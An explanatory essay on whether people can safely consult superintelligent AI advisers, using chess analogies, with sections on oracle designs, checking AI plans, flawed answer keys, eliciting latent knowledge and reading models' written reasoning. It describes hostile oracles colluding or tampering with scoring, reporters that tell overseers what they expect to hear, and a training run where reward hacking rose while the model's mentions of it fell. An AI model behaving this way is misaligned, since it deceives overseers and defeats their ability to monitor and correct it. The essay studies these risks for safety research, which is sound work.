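A counterfactual oracle predicts the profit a company would make if nobody saw the prediction, which may differ from the profit it actually makes. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company made 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the correct counterfactual prediction was 6. Publishing it raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the published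 prediction was wrong. An oracle rewarded for predicting the real outcome would have predicted 10.5, the only figure that would still be correct after publication (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). Such an oracle would be more accurate, but partly because its predictions changed the profits.

The method works only for questions that someone will settle even if nobody reads the oracle's answer. A chess player who asks how a queen sacrifice will turn out must still try it if the answer is erased, or the automatic system will have no result to score the answer against. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the same about medicine, where the oracle has an incentive to judge a treatment correctly only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. Testing after an erasure is easy in chess but could be disastrous with an untested plan for the whole world. People also shouldn't respond to an erasure by asking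 a second oracle, because the first might expect this and predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer.

The design also assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic system and cares only about its reward for the current question. A hostile oracle would give up its reward for the one erased game in 100 if it could make the advisee lose the other 99. The counterfactual oracle is therefore a way to avoid building a hostile adviser, but it does not protect against one that already exists.

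Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe to read. A chess oracle that names one move comes close to this. With about 30 legal moves, its message contains slightly less than five bits of information, or about as much as five yes-or-no answers. That is too little for a persuasive speech. But if two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, and people cannot check either half separately, they could together deliver a dangerous message. A short message can also be bad advice, since the oracle can still name a losing move.

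### Where the world differs from chess

The rules of chess are fixed, and both players know them. A perfect oracle can see much further ahead than the advisee, but it can't use a kind of move that the advisee has never heard of. A superintelligent adviser might do so in the real world. Yudkowsky gives the example of people in the tenth century who received the plans for an air conditioner. They could have checked every part against the drawing and still not expected cold air to come out, because they did not know how pressure affects temperature.

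Chess players also agree on what counts as winning. If a hospital asks an oracle how to shorten its waiting list, the oracle might propose turning patients away, which would shorten the list but defeat the hospital's purpose in asking. The groups that could agree on what makes an oracle safe would disagree again as soon as they asked it what to do.

Reading a suggested chess move cannot hurt the player, and following it can cost no more than the game. Advice about the world can do far more damage, which greatly increases how much trust it requires. If the present situation has a value of 0, good advice would raise it to 1 and hostile advice would lower it to −99, the break-even formula gives

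p > (0 + 99) / (1 + 99) = 0.99.

Even an advisee who would follow a chess oracle that was probably friendly should ignore this adviser unless there is less than a 1 per cent chance that it is hostile.

Finally, a chess player who loses can start again, and both track records and test games depend on this. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that science usually allows unlimited retries but that aligning a superintelligence will not, because people would not survive a serious failure. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that people must succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it.

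In other ways the world is easier than chess. Nature does not search for the most damaging reply, so a plan with a small flaw may still work fairly well. People can often carry out a plan in stages and stop if something looks wrong. They can also choose to do nothing, which a chess player cannot. The chess comparison therefore overstates the danger of consulting an oracle on some questions and understates it on others. An oracle that names the factors of a large number is safer to consult than a chess oracle, because anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. An oracle that proposes a way to reorganise the economy is much more dangerous, because its advice lacks all four of the safeguards that chess provides.

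### Could people check a plan that mattered?

Yudkowsky thinks no plan is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before acting on it. If people could work out all of a plan's effects from what they already knew, the AI that produced it would be no more capable than they are in that field. A plan worth asking a superintelligence for would rely on facts people did not know, as the air conditioner does. They could not then predict its results, and a hostile AI could hide harm among the effects they missed.

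People can sometimes check an answer they could not have found themselves, so this argument goes too far if it means that they never can. A beginner who would never discover a forced mate in two can still confirm all 30 lines that prove it. But a chess player needs to check only whether the game ends in mate, while someone judging a plan for the world also has to consider its side effects.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues that people may not even be able to get such a plan in writing. He compares it to a list of moves written before a chess game, which would have to cover every possible reply. Research branches in a similar way. If each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, a complete plan for 20 experiments has 10²⁰ branches. Scientists avoid this by waiting for each result before planning the next experiment. Soares concludes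 that an oracle asked for a powerful plan would give one of four responses.

| The oracle's response | What it means for the users |
|---|---|
| It finds no plan | They have gained nothing |
| It runs out of time or memory | They have gained nothing |
| It proposes using another AI that can respond to events | They need to know that the other AI is safe |
| It asks for each new observation and then recommends one action | They are following advice they do not understand |

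Users who received the last response would be in the same position as the chess advisee. Soares allows that some valuable goals might not require so much flexibility, and that an AI could perhaps cure cancer through a vast amount of rapid trial and error. But none of the ways he knows to protect the world from dangerous AI look that simple.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking and certainly too confident. He argues that in almost every field of research and development, judging work is much easier than producing it. He also doesn't think people need a single decisive plan. An AI could point out a flaw in a safety method, design an experiment that exposes the flaw or suggest a repair, and people could judge each contribution separately. The best example for his side is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which appeared after he wrote and took far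 longer to produce than to check.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, would probably not find that example persuasive. He agrees that judging is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science, but thinks this is because those fields have precise, robust definitions. Even in physics, judging becomes hard when nobody has a good mathematical description of the phenomenon. Alignment research still lacks such descriptions for what it most needs to judge, including whether an AI has a certain goal.

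Wentworth's best-known example also involves air conditioners. A portable unit with one hose takes air from the room, heats it and blows it outside, and warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose would avoid this, but buyers can feel the cold air from the machine and give it good reviews without noticing the warm air coming in elsewhere. Christiano replied that the loss was smaller than Wentworth had suggested, and that buyers might reasonably accept it for a cheaper and simpler machine. The reviews cannot settle this, because buyers could be satisfied whether or not they understood the trade-off.

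People could also use AI to help them judge, perhaps through debate. The question is then whether people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can produce them. Sceptics worry that convincing proposals vastly outnumber sound ones. Others doubt that many bad proposals would still convince a leading researcher after a week's study.

Some invented numbers help to show what each side needs to be true. Let reviewers accept every sound proposal and one unsound proposal in 1,000. If only one in a million of the proposals an AI might write is sound, and the AI keeps writing until the reviewers accept one, the chance that the accepted proposal is sound is about

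0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

But if the AI is honestly looking for sound proposals and finds one on every third attempt, 99.8 per cent of the proposals that the same reviewers accept will be sound. Christiano's optimism therefore depends on what the AI is trying to do as well as on how easily people can judge its work.

Joe Carlsmith takes an intermediate position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to judge than others, and is most optimistic about work that people can test by experiment or check with formal methods. He is less confident about research that consists mainly of conceptual arguments. But he hopes AI could first do a great deal of testable work, which would make it safer to automate the rest.

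This strategy needs an AI capable enough to help but not so capable that people can no longer supervise it. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* points out that development might be hard to stop at that level. A system that could do research on its own might soon be followed by one far beyond human ability.

Results from 2026 broadly fit Carlsmith's distinction. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, but had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The best agents were excellent at well-defined physics calculations, but the researchers explain that a physicist reaches such a calculation only after building a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into something calculable.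 In their experience, which they say they cannot quantify, agents choose uninteresting problems and are poor at switching to an easier one when stuck.

So AI has advanced fastest where people can say exactly what counts as success, as one would also expect from Wentworth's argument. This does not settle whether people could recognise an AI's good solution to a less well-defined problem. Yudkowsky's claim about plans powerful enough to save the world is also untested, because nobody has tried to check such a plan.

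### When the answer key is wrong

Even in a field with precise answers, experts can misjudge a system that calculates better than they do. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics, each of which a leading expert could typically solve in about a day or less. The answers were numbers that an AI could not easily guess, so the researchers could grade an AI's responses against the specialists' solutions.

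The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions and, after correcting them, confirmed that Astra had been right in all of those cases. The only problem it failed, which no other model solved either, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and depended partly on a play on words.

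Older tests seem to have had similar faults. According to the subtitle of *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts who regraded leading physics tests found broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score.

A few mistakes in an answer key matter more as the system under test improves. Suppose the key is wrong on four problems out of 50 and the AI is wrong on a different one. They will disagree on five problems, and the key will be at fault in four. An examiner who trusted the key would think the AI was wrong 10 per cent of the time, when it was wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

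Correcting the answer key only where it disagrees with the AI can raise the AI's score but never lower it, because when the AI and the specialist make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to recheck the answer. This bias probably had little effect on Astra's score, since two independent mistakes will seldom produce the same hard-to-guess number, but it could have a large effect on yes-or-no questions.

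The episode gives Christiano some support, since the specialists could recognise their errors once they had a reason to recheck. But they could check Astra's claim by going back over the calculation, which a beginner cannot do with a quiet chess move. A hostile oracle would also claim that the answer key was wrong, and the beginner would have no way to tell whether it was.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

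Errors in an answer key do more damage if developers use the key for training. A system that solved the physics problems correctly would lose reward wherever the specialists had made a mistake, while one that predicted what the specialists would write would earn full reward. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, described the general problem in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI to report what it knows.

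In a chess version of the problem, developers have a strong engine and want to add a reporter, a part that tells a beginner what the engine has worked out. They train the reporter on positions the beginner has already judged and reward it for giving the same verdict. They hope to get what ARC calls a direct translator, which puts the engine's knowledge into words. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what the beginner would believe and reports that instead.

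| Position | Engine's verdict | Direct translator reports | Human simulator reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in one move | Win | Win | Win |
| King and queen against king | Win | Win | Win |
| The 262-move win with rook and knight | Win | Win | Draw |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever the beginner judges correctly, so the developers cannot use those positions to tell which one they have. Where the beginner is wrong, training favours the simulator. If the beginner misjudges 100 of 10,000 training positions, the translator will match 99 per cent of the beginner's verdicts and the simulator will match all of them. Asking the reporter whether it is honest would not help either, because the simulator would give the reassuring answer that the beginner expects.

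In chess, the developers can avoid this problem by letting the games finish and training the reporter on the results. They don't have this option in ARC's example, where an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people reward it when their camera shows the diamond in place at the end. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and steals the real one, the AI earns the same reward as if it had protected the diamond, so training may teach it to make the camera show a diamond, whether or not the real one is safe. People judging advice about the world may likewise have only indirect evidence of the result, and the adviser may be able to affect that evidence.

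ARC considered many solutions and looked for ways each could fail. One was to use more skilled judges, who would make fewer mistakes, but the reporter could learn to simulate them too. Another was to favour simple reporters, because looking up what the AI already knows should be simpler than simulating a person. But an AI might represent the diamond only as an enormous collection of atoms, and translating that into ordinary language could be harder than predicting what a person would say.

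A cleverer idea is to attach the reporter to a differently built AI whose internal workings it has never learned to read. A direct translator should get confused, while a simulator would carry on fluently because it never relied on those workings, just as someone faking Chinese translation could also "translate" a recording in an invented language. But if developers trained reporters to pass this test, they might get a simulator that produced gibberish whenever they changed the AI.

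Some of these failures may never happen in practice. ARC assumed the worst because it wanted a method that people could rely on even with a superintelligence. Its objections show that none of the methods it examined is guaranteed to meet that standard. They don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Explanations as evidence of motive

Developers might hope to find out what an AI is really doing by reading its reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps sometimes include a plan to take a shortcut. In reward hacking, a model uses such a shortcut to earn its reward without doing the task properly.

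Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the run, while words related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

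The table shows what these figures imply for every 100 hacks at the start, if the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of hacking did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking had become more common and much harder to see, but someone who only counted the words would have thought it had fallen by more than half. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

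The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. The comparison is mildly encouraging, because the model kept mentioning its hacks when it had nothing to gain by hiding them. Written reasoning is probably most informative when nobody has used it to reward or punish the model. Even then, a model may be able to control what its reasoning reveals. According to Cheng, an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

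An adviser's argument for a claim is much easier to check than its motive for making the claim. Suppose a chess oracle says that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in three moves. The player can check this by working through the opponent's possible replies. But if the oracle says it suggested the sacrifice because it wants the player to win, the player cannot check that from the board, and a hostile oracle would say the same thing.
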